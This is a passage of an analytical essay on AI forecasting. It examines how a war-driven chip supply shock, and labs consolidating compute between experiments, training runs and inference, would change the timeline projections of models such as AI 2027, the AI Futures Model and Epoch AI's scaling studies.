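The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If a lab always divides its R&D compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total, and the equation becomes:

growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which implies that γ was roughly constant too. With γ constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in R&D compute, so halving compute growth would also halve time horizon growth.

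The compute in this result is a lab's, not the world's stock or the largest run, although a supply shock would affect it through both. Taken literally, the result also implies that a lab's progress would eventually stop if its R&D compute stopped growing and the split stayed the same.

That would take a long time, though. Whitfill and colleagues say that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate within months, but they are describing a world in which compute is still growing fast. With experiment compute frozen, the second equation implies that progress slows gradually. If algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year before the freeze and β is 1, they would improve about 4.8-fold over the next three years, compared with 43-fold on the old trend. The paper doesn't estimate β separately, and the three-year figure would be about 8-fold if β were 0.5 and 3-fold if it were 2.

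### How well the evidence supports it

If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales for models built with the same algorithms. The researchers checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

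They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Compute explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the big ones with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

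The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and other theories would also predict a straight line. The estimate of γ was 0.454, so a run five times as large gives a time horizon about twice as long if the algorithms stay the same. If the time horizon normally doubles every seven months, that increase equals a little over seven months of progress.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030. In the forecast, compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown begins.

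These delays would be longer if the flattening at the top of the line is real. In a version of the model that allows for it, AI that can do one-week tasks with a 50% success rate is delayed by seven years instead of two. The central estimate of algorithmic progress, the 3.5-fold a year used above, is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

None of these forecasts includes a war. The slowdown they project is gradual, whereas a supply shock could stop the growth of a lab's compute within a year. The delays are useful mainly for showing how sensitive the model is to slower growth in R&D compute.

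### Could AI researchers make up for missing experiments?

The model's biggest limitation is that its second equation leaves out researchers. The model therefore can't produce a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do AI research so well that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. The paper acknowledges this and says its forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

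An appendix to the paper adds human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI systems doing research can grow much faster than a company's staff.

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls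 to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included.

Training compute isn't the same as R&D compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Counting that compute separately brings the share of the acceleration due to AI itself below half. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

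software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this formula, a lab that loses half its R&D compute makes progress 27% more slowly, or needs 76% more research labour, human or AI, to keep its old pace. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation, by contrast, if β is 1, halving experiment compute cuts the pace of algorithmic progress almost in half at first, and no amount of extra labour can make up for it.

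Greenblatt's formula seems closer to what labs report, at least for now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day and run more experiments as a result, though OpenAI expects other bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than agent use and experiment counts suggest. After a supply shock, compute for those experiments would be one of the bottlenecks. AI systems that do research also need chips. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

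Experiments also need more compute over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. If that continued for three years after a freeze, a lab could run only an eighth as many of its most demanding experiments.

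### How labs divide their R&D compute

The effect of moving chips from experiments to a final run depends on how many chips each has to begin with. Only three companies have published or leaked enough to allow an estimate, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put together:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
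|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares cover the final runs of all the models that each company released, so the largest run alone took a smaller share. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of its video models, and would be about 12% without them.

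The table measures dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because their chips stay busy while chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or after a crash. OpenAI's figures also come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and its final runs have probably changed a good deal since then.

Dean divided the compute differently in the *AI 2027* forecast, giving training runs 40% of OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and research experiments only 4%. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since Dean's training category isn't limited to the final runs of released models. Labs could settle the question by publishing their own numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly disclose how they allocate their compute.

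A company behind the leaders can manage with fewer experiments because it can copy methods that others have already tested. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that DeepSeek had earlier come close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The leading lab has nobody to copy, so it has to run its own experiments. If it stopped them to build one enormous model, its followers would soon have less to copy.

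### When a bigger run replaces experiments

Whitfill and colleagues also worked out what happens when the split between experiments and training changes. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so in the long run a change in the split affects effective compute as follows:

change in effective compute = change in C × (change in E)^0.95

Suppose a lab spends 10% of its R&D compute on its final training run and 90% on experiments, about the proportions at OpenAI in 2024. It can enlarge the run by cutting experiments or by bringing in outside chips. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its starting value.

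| What the lab does | Final run | Experiments | Effective compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts experiments slightly | 2 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Cuts experiments almost in half | 5 | 0.56 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Cuts nearly all experiments | 9 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Uses outside chips for the run | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Uses outside chips for both | 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

If a lab makes its training run five times larger by taking chips from experiments, it gains only about as much as it would from a run 2.9 times larger with its experiments intact. Making the run nine times larger this way gains almost nothing in the long term, because the lab's algorithms fall so far behind. The lab keeps the whole gain from a larger run if the extra chips come from outside the lab.

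Under the formula, the best share of R&D compute for the final run is about 51%, far more than any company in the sample puts there. The formula may undervalue experiments, in which case cutting them would do more harm than the table indicates. Or labs may keep their final runs small for commercial reasons, since a bigger model costs more to run for every user. If so, a government that wanted one very capable system and didn't care about cheap subscriptions could make its run several times bigger while losing only a modest amount of research.

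There is some evidence that a bigger run also gets more out of existing algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save a larger fraction of the compute in larger runs. If newer innovations behave the same way, a developer with a much bigger run would gain some algorithmic progress without new experiments. But these results cover only pretraining and stop in 2023, and somebody still had to discover the two changes.

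The table shows long-run effects, but a single large run might need the chips for only a few months. If a lab stopped all its experiments for 100 days, it would lose at most 100 days of algorithmic progress, a factor of about 1.4 at the usual 3.5-fold annual rate. A trend-sized run in late 2026 would already use around half of OpenAI's R&D chips, so adding the other half would double the run's compute. That gain is larger than the 1.4-fold loss, which would mostly affect the lab's next model because engineers settle most of a run's methods before it starts.

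Moving chips into one training run is worthwhile as a one-time surge, especially in a race. But a lab that kept growing its runs this way every year would be training with outdated algorithms. If it ran no experiments alongside an 11-month run, it would miss about a threefold improvement in algorithms, which is nearly as much as a leading company could hope to gain by gathering other people's chips.

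A national project might lose less. Competing labs keep their results secret, so they presumably repeat many of each other's experiments. If a government merged the labs, they could share results, and the project could move the compute used for repeated experiments to the final run without slowing research much. Nobody has measured how much duplication there is.

### The first system and widespread use

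Forecasters often speak of the date when AI "arrives", which can refer to at least two dates. The first is when somebody finishes training a system with a given ability, and the second is when enough copies are running to change the economy. A bigger training run can bring the first date forward, but the second still depends on having enough chips to run the copies.

A lab would need very little compute to put the first system to work internally. Dean projected that in early 2027 a leading lab could use 6% of its compute to run about 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each at roughly 20 times human thinking speed. That 6% is about 400,000 H100e, or around 1% of the chips that were probably running at the end of 2026. That many copies could do a great deal of AI research, or design weapons. A government that wanted the system for such purposes might not need any other chips.

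Dean assumed that the lab would have new chips designed for inference, with about twice the memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) for the same computing power. A shock at the start of 2027 would prevent factories from making them, and the lab would get roughly half as much work from its 400,000 H100e. This gives a crude estimate of how much AI labour the whole stock could supply:

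300,000 copies × 20 × ½ = 3 million workers at human speed

3 million ÷ 400,000 H100e = 7.5 workers per H100e

The roughly 47 million H100e running at the end of 2029, three years into a shock, could therefore do as much thinking as about 350 million people, or around a tenth of the world's workforce, if they did nothing else. Working without sleep might triple that figure, but AI agents also generate a lot of text on steps that a person would skip. Without the shock, the trend would lead to about 740 million H100e by the same date, equivalent to 5.6 billion workers, which is more than the number of people who have jobs.

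All of these inputs are uncertain, but most of them don't affect the ratio between the two cases, which is about 16 to 1 regardless of how many chips a worker needs. Consolidation doesn't narrow that gap because it only moves existing chips.

Better algorithms could close part of this gap. Dean expected the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 without losing ability, which would let the same chips run about five times as many copies. This progress depends on experiments, so a developer who moved chips from research to the largest run would also delay widespread use.

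Moving chips into one training run takes them away from serving users only briefly. When a 100-day run ends, the chips can go back to serving users, now with a better model. The shortage that remains comes from the factories that stopped, and would exist even without the run.

### What it costs to cut off users

Chips that serve users are the other large reserve inside a lab. A lab that splits its compute evenly between R&D and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, would double its R&D compute by taking all the inference chips. The gain is smaller for a lab that already favours research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI down by moving chips the other way, from research to customers. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and ends with 51% serving customers. A lab that starts with 66% in research could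 expand its research compute by about half at most, even if it switched off everything else.

The direct loss is revenue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024 and earned about $3.7 billion, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on inference. A lab that moved its inference chips to training would lose the revenue they supported and still have to pay rent on them.

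If Anthropic had turned away every customer for 100 days, it would have lost about $18 billion in revenue at its sales pace in the third quarter of 2026, while still owing nearly $11 billion for compute. If half of its 3 to 5 million H100e were serving users, renting the same number elsewhere for 100 days would cost $11 to $18 billion at $3 an hour each, so it would do better to rent. At triple the price, the rent would be $32 to $54 billion, and cutting off customers would look cheaper. But customers would also be short of compute and would pay more for what they could get, so Anthropic would lose more revenue by cutting them off.

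Some of those customers wouldn't come back. A business that had built its software around one lab's model would move to a competitor that was still serving customers. The loss could be large because sales have been growing so fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 the essay covers. Todd also points out that revenue pays for more compute. Revenue would matter less for this while there were no new chips to buy, but a lab would still need it to outbid others for existing chips.

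A rich lab could bear these costs for a few months. Google has advertising income, and investors have so far funded Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of their sales. But lenders would be less generous to a company that had just cut off its customers. The lab would more likely ration use than end it, keeping its best-paying customers and dropping free accounts.

A government could sustain the losses for longer than a company could. If the United States spent the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of the Apollo programme, it would spend about $67 billion every 100 days, more than three times what it would need to replace Anthropic's lost sales. The government could also choose which companies' services to interrupt. Taking some of the chips that select posts and advertisements would cost Meta and Google a lot of money but do the public little harm. Taking the chips that businesses use for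 everyday work would be harder to sustain, particularly in a war, when the government would want those businesses to produce more.

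## Which compute figure do timeline models use?

Recent timeline models mostly use the compute of one leading developer, which is more than its largest training run needs but far less than the world's stock of chips. Older models used the money a developer would spend on one run, and some studies start from global chip production. Hardly any of them increase the largest run's share of the world's chips when chips become scarce, so anyone modelling a supply shock has to decide how that share would change.

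A simple product links these figures:

largest run = world stock × leader's share of it × part of the leader's chips in the run × FLOP per chip

The late-2026 estimates give 42 million H100e × one-sixth × 20% = 1.4 million H100e, which perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A supply shock reduces the 42 million, consolidation raises the one-sixth or the 20%, and longer training extends the 100 days. A war's effect on a forecast depends on which of these terms the model includes and which of them can change.

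### Models based on spending

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made the earliest compute forecasts by estimating how many operations per second a human brain performs and predicting when computers would match it, so they didn't need to consider who owned the chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and later moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing in about 2000, each expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

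Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" looked at training instead. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and asked when a developer would be able and willing to pay for that much. The median answer was 2050. The compute figure in this kind of forecast is the size of a single run:

largest run = spending on the run ÷ price per FLOP

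Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure. It combines an estimate of the compute that transformative AI needs with projections of algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the availability and cost of compute.

A supply shock enters the formula as a higher price. At $3 per H100e per hour, a training run that keeps to the trend would cost about $10 billion in late 2026. If the price tripled, the same budget would buy a run a third as large, but a developer willing to spend $30 billion could still do the full-sized run. The formula doesn't include the number of chips available, so the run's share of the world's chip stock can rise as far as the budget allows.

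That is a fair description of consolidation by rental until the spending exceeds the cost of renting every available chip. Renting all 42 million running H100e for 100 days at $3 an hour would cost about $300 billion. At the same price and duration, a $1 trillion run would need more than three times as many chips as exist. In normal times this hardly matters, because the money would pay for new chips. After a shock it wouldn't, so the modeller has to cap the run at the compute available.

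Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE took their training requirement from Cotra's approach and added the effect of AI on research. Both split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

Since research also uses compute, these models start from a larger pool than one run needs and allocate part of it to training. A supply shock would shrink the pool or slow its growth, and a modeller could offset some of the loss by allocating a larger share to the largest run. The modeller would also have to change the model's hardware assumptions, because better chip designs are of little use without factories to make them.

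Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

### Models that start from the world's chips

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 derives the size of the largest training run from the world's chip supply and assumes that chip production grows by 30 to 100% a year. To model a supply shock, one would reduce that growth rate.

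Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10 to 40% of the existing chip supply. In an appendix, it derives a central figure of 26%, with a range of 16 to 40%, from the stocks at the start of 2024. Google had the most chips, with 0.4 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents out of 1.5 to 3.5 million in the world. Epoch then reduced Google's share by a fifth to leave some chips for serving users.

Even the bottom of the 10 to 40% range is well above the 3 or 4% of running chips that a trend-sized run would have used in late 2026. The study estimates how large a run could be if a developer wanted the largest one possible, so it assumes a good deal of consolidation from the start. If 47 million H100e are still running three years into a shock, 10 to 40% of them is 5 to 19 million, roughly 3 to 13 times as many as the trend-sized run would have used. This is similar to the headroom estimated above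 for companies and governments.

But the study would assign the same 10 to 40% share without a war, so the share cancels out when the two cases are compared. The largest run therefore shrinks in proportion to the chip stock, even though the study assumes one developer can gather a large part of the world's chips. Consolidation reduces the implied delay only if it goes further after a shock than it would have otherwise.

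The fifth set aside for users causes another problem. Epoch AI reasons that a lab should spend about as much compute on running a model as it spent on training it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, this year's training needs four times as much as running last year's models:

part used for training = growth ÷ (growth + 1) = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

If a shock stops growth, the same formula gives a training share of 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The developer's largest run would then get about 16% of the world's chips instead of 26%, which is the opposite of consolidation. A lab could still put 80% into training, but it would have to turn away users. The 26% therefore depends on fast growth, and a modeller shouldn't apply it unchanged to a war.

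*AI Economy Timelines*, an anonymous online project, separates global compute from the largest training run more clearly than most timeline models. It first estimates the world's usable AI compute for each year, then calculates the largest run from that total. It warns against using the growth of one to forecast the other. In its main scenario, the largest run grows 28% a year to 2040. In its slowest scenario, which combines a chip bottleneck with heavy use of chips for inference, it grows 14% a year.

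The model's structure suits the problem, but its numbers are weak. The main scenario puts the largest training run of 2024 at 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost three times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. The slowest scenario also assumes that chips are scarce and training has low priority, but a lab or government gathering chips after a shock would give training high priority.

### AI 2027's two factors

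In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean splits the growth of the leading company's compute into two parts. The world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, because chips get about 1.35 times as efficient and factories make about 1.65 times as much chip area. The leader's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold a year:

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

(A later part of the forecast gives 1.4-fold growth in the share, which would make the leader's growth about 3.2-fold.) On a logarithmic scale, growth in the stock accounts for two-thirds of the leader's growth and the rising share for one-third.

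Both parts of Dean's projection have been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected a stock of 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, and the actual number running then was probably 33 to 42 million. Dean also projected that the leading company would have 14% of the stock during 2026, and OpenAI probably had about a sixth by the end of the year.

Dean then calculates the scenario's training runs from the stock, the leader's percentage share and the percentage of the leader's compute that goes to training. Multiplying the two percentages gives the last column below.

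| Model in the scenario | World stock, H100e | Leader's share | Part used for training | Training's share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 (late 2024 to mid-2025) | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 (mid-2025 to early 2026) | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 (early 2026 to early 2027) | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 (early to mid-2027) | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
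| Agent-4 (late 2027) | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

The leading company's share of the world's chips triples, but the share of the world's chips used for training peaks at 5% and then falls, because the company moves chips to experiments once AI can do much of the research. So even in a forecast where one company gathers chips quickly, the largest training run doesn't necessarily use a growing share of the world's chips.

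Now suppose a shock stops the stock from growing and the modeller changes nothing else. The first factor drops from 2.25 to 1, so the leader's compute grows only through its rising share, at 1.5-fold a year. After three years it has grown 3.4-fold, as much as in one year without the shock. On the old trend it would have grown 39-fold.

A leader that started with a sixth of the world's chips would have 25% after one year, 38% after two and 56% after three. A share of 25% is the most a company could plausibly reach, and 56% would probably take a government.

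A deeper problem with changing only the first factor is that the second depends on it. A leader normally raises its share by buying a larger fraction of the new chips than it holds of the existing stock. To go from 14% to 21% of a stock that grows 2.25-fold, it has to get about 27% of the chips added that year, and nobody else has to give any up. If the stock is frozen, every chip the leader gains has to come from someone else. Going from a sixth to a quarter of 42 million H100e would mean taking more than 3.5 million, or about 12 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

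A shock to the stock therefore also removes the usual reason for the share to rise. Any further rise would depend on rental, mergers and compulsion, and the share's old growth rate is weak evidence about those. If the leader gathered no chips, its compute would stay flat. If the government merged its rivals into it, its compute could grow much more than 1.5-fold in the first year.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI*, a forum essay that adds an invasion to *AI 2027*, considers such a merger. In its scenario, the inflow of new chips to American companies falls 12- to 18-fold, but the government may respond by giving the leader its rivals' compute, which immediately multiplies the leader's total by 2.5. A leader that started with a sixth of the world's chips would then hold 42%, near the bottom of the range for a US government that compelled most owners.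 The main difference is that the essay treats the transfer as immediate, when it would probably take a year or two.

The essay's simulation is also optimistic about how quickly factories would recover. After the invasion, the inflow starts from a lower level but still grows 3.4-fold a year. If nothing else changed, it would return to its pre-war level in two to two and a half years, whereas recovery from a serious war would more likely take three to five.

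The simulation measures progress by adding up all the operations the leading company performs each month. An alternative version gives compute less weight by adding up the square roots of the monthly totals, so four times the compute produces twice the progress. Both versions base the forecast on the leading company's total compute and don't include its largest run as a separate figure.

*AI 2027* used another model for the takeoff, the period between AI that outperforms the best human programmers (a "superhuman coder") and superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes this model in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026). The forecasters estimated how long a company's human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. If people needed three years and AI made research five times as fast, the step would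 take 0.6 years.

That calculation assumes that the company gets no new chips after the first milestone. A shock during the takeoff would therefore not change the forecast, whichever compute figure the modeller cut. The assumption is a fairly mild simplification for a takeoff that lasts about a year. It also means the model already describes a lab with a fixed set of chips, which is roughly the position of a lab after a supply shock.

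### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a replacement called the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff, and the later steps to superintelligence. Its main compute input is a projection of the leading AI project's compute, much as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's compute.

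A reader who discussed the AI Futures Model with its developers summarized the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The one that matters most here is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on experiment compute and coding labour, which can come from people or AI. Research effort improves the algorithms, but each improvement takes more effort than the last.

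The model divides the leading project's compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. If a supply shock left the project with half the compute that the forecast had projected, all three would get half. By default, throughput depends on experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and coding labour can partly substitute for compute. Halving both experiment compute and coding labour would therefore reduce throughput by at most 36%:

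1 − 0.5^0.65 ≈ 36%

This is between the 27% loss that Greenblatt's formula implies and the loss of nearly half in a model where experiment compute is the only input. In the AI Futures Model, as in the other two, a project's research falls by a smaller percentage than its compute.

Because the percentages are fixed, a project in the model doesn't respond to a shortage by moving chips into training. The developers considered letting projects choose the best split, but found "best" hard to define. In theory, a lab that wanted the best model by the end of the year should put every chip into experiments until some date, then every chip into training. That split wouldn't suit a real lab, which also has to serve users and prepare another model.

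When the developers replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model with the AI Futures model, they lowered their projections of the leading project's compute and staff, which moved the forecast date of a superhuman coder back by about a year. Adding experiment compute as an input to software progress moved it back by about another year. In the older model, only labour improved software, so a shortage of chips for experiments would not have slowed algorithmic progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that even in the newer model, most of the progress comes from software in most simulations.

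An exchange in the comments also suggests how much compute growth matters. A user made the growth in AI's time horizon less favourable and noticed that the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence widened from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers suspected the cause was slower compute growth by the time takeoff began. To test this, the developer changed a different setting to delay the Automated Coder to about the same date, around the start of 2040, and the gap was again four years and two months. The developer noted another possible cause but thought slower compute growth was probably the larger one.

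The group has revised its forecasts twice since then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. The dates moved mostly because of faster progress on METR's tasks and the strength of new models. The update lists no change in how the model treats compute, so the earlier dates don't reflect a more optimistic view of chip supply.

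The second revision, in mid-2026, did change the treatment of compute. The timeline model now simulates the leading AI model's training run. Previously, a software discovery improved the project's AI immediately. Now the project must first train a model with the new methods, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The developers wanted this change partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

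A war could also reduce compute, so a modeller can use the same feature to study a supply shock. Choosing what to enter is harder, because the model takes the compute of one project, and a fall in the world's chip production doesn't determine how much that project would have. The project might keep its existing chips, and its compute would then stay flat or slowly decline as chips failed. It might lose rented chips to their owners, as Anthropic could lose SpaceX's. Or it might gather chips from others and have more compute a year into the war than at the start.

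A modeller who thinks in terms of global compute would probably enter a flat line, since the stock would hardly change for three years. One who thinks in terms of the largest run would either let the leader's compute keep growing until the headroom ran out or raise the percentage that goes to training. Raising the percentage would take chips from experiments, and the model would include that loss, whereas adding outside chips would increase the compute for both training and experiments. The AI Futures Model can represent either kind of consolidation, but the modeller has to decide how much of each to assume.

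The baseline projections of compute without a shock would also need updating. As of mid-2026, the developers hadn't revised them since December 2025, and one developer had come to expect more spending on data centres. If the baseline is too low, the model will understate a shock's effect.

### How the models compare

| Model | Compute figure | Where a supply shock enters | Can the largest run's share of chips rise in response? |
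|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Spending on one run | Price of compute | Yes, with no limit except the budget |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and GATE | A pool of compute shared among several uses | Size of the pool | Yes, if the modeller allocates more to training |
| Epoch AI's scaling study (2024) | World chip production | Growth of production | No, one developer gets the same 10–40% in every case |
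| Dean's compute forecast (2025) | World stock × leader's share × part used for training | Growth of the stock | No, the shares follow their own projections |
| *AI 2027* takeoff model (2025) | None after the superhuman coder | Nowhere | Not applicable |
| *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI* | All of the leader's compute | Inflow of new chips | Not modelled, but a merger multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5 |
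| AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026) | The leading project's compute | Projection of that project's compute | Only if the modeller changes the projection or the split |

Modellers can add consolidation to the recent models, but the models don't predict it. To predict it, a model would need at least a price for existing chips, several labs competing for them, and a government that might step in, but no model in the table includes all three.

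Models based on one company's compute are probably the best place to start, because they include the leading company's experiments as well as its training run. A model of only the largest run would count chips moved from experiments to that run as a pure gain, while a model of only the world's stock would count a chip the same whether it was used to select advertisements or to do work in a frontier lab.

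### How forecasters handle war

Few forecasters quantify the risk of war. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did so in 2023, when they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by wars, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Without that factor, the result would have been just under 0.6%.

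Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give war a probability in this forecast but no compute figure. They expected an invasion to cut TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years and delay their milestone by years. Their estimate of that delay leaves out the chips already installed. The omission is reasonable for this milestone, because doing nearly all human work would take far more chips than training the first capable system, and consolidating installed chips can't supply them. They gave a 46% probability to another of the ten factors, a massive increase in the production of chips and power.

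One commenter thought TSMC's importance had been overestimated, because Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently made its leading graphics chips at Samsung. The reply was that AI would still be feasible without TSMC but would probably take a few years longer. Nvidia would have to redesign its chips and win capacity from Samsung's other customers, and companies might hesitate to build new factories during a conflict.

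The reply also said that the outcome would depend on the date. In 2023 Apple could have outbid Nvidia for Samsung's capacity. By 2035 Nvidia might be able to outbid anyone, but it might also be using Samsung's factories already, which would leave no spare capacity to move to. Nvidia has become far richer since that exchange, so the shortage of factories and packaging now looks like a more serious obstacle than being outbid.

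Another commenter objected to the multiplication itself. A war might delay AI but AI could still arrive by 2043, so it wasn't clear what the 70% was a probability of. Sanders agreed that this was possible. The reply to the first commenter was that if AI was likely to arrive in the last five or ten years before 2043, a delay of a few years might have an even chance of pushing it past that date.

That makes the 70% easier to interpret:

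chance of derailment = chance of a disruptive war × chance that the delay misses the deadline

30% = 60% × 50%

If every disruptive war had a 50% chance of causing a miss, the 30% estimate would imply a 60% chance of such a war in the two decades to 2043. Someone who expected a shorter delay would have to assume a higher chance of war to reach 30%. The choice of compute figure therefore matters even when a forecast doesn't include one.

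Since its mid-2026 revision, the AI Futures Project has handled the problem by making its published dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had been assuming they did not.

Their example of an excluded delay is government intervention to slow AI down, and they don't say whether a war would count. A blockade isn't a technical limit in the usual sense, but once factories have stopped, the fastest feasible pace is slower than it was. The most natural reading is that their dates are for a world without such a war. A reader who wants to know when AI will actually arrive also has to estimate the chance of a war and its effect.

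*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a model can reasonably leave out outside shocks, but that forecasters should say so clearly and estimate the chance of a shock where it is significant. When the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project's forecasts didn't mention a conflict. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario the essay cites, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

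The critic mainly argues that a war could start for reasons unrelated to AI. When many forecasters expected a takeoff in about 2027, there was little time for a war to start first. Once some of them moved their dates into the 2030s, the expected takeoff period overlapped much more with the period when a war might start. The essay cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 22%. The author thought this was slightly too high, but believed the market didn't count blockades, which could also stop chip exports.

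Kokotajlo objected that the essay misrepresented the group's timelines, and the author changed it to say that only some of the forecasters had medians for superintelligence in the 2030s. The group's dates have since moved earlier, which weakens the argument a little. But a median of 2028 or 2030 still puts half the probability on later years, and a war could also come before the median date.

The new condition answers part of the criticism, because readers now know that the dates describe the fastest feasible path. It doesn't provide the odds that the critic asked for. How much those odds would change a forecast depends on what a war does to the leading developer. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of some capability by a certain year if there is no war, and the chance of a war before then is 30%. If the war cuts the chance of the capability to 20%, the overall forecast is:

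70% × 50% + 30% × 20% = 41%

If the leader can gather enough existing chips to keep the chance at 45%, the overall forecast is 48.5%, and leaving the war out would hardly change it.

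## How long is the delay under each choice?

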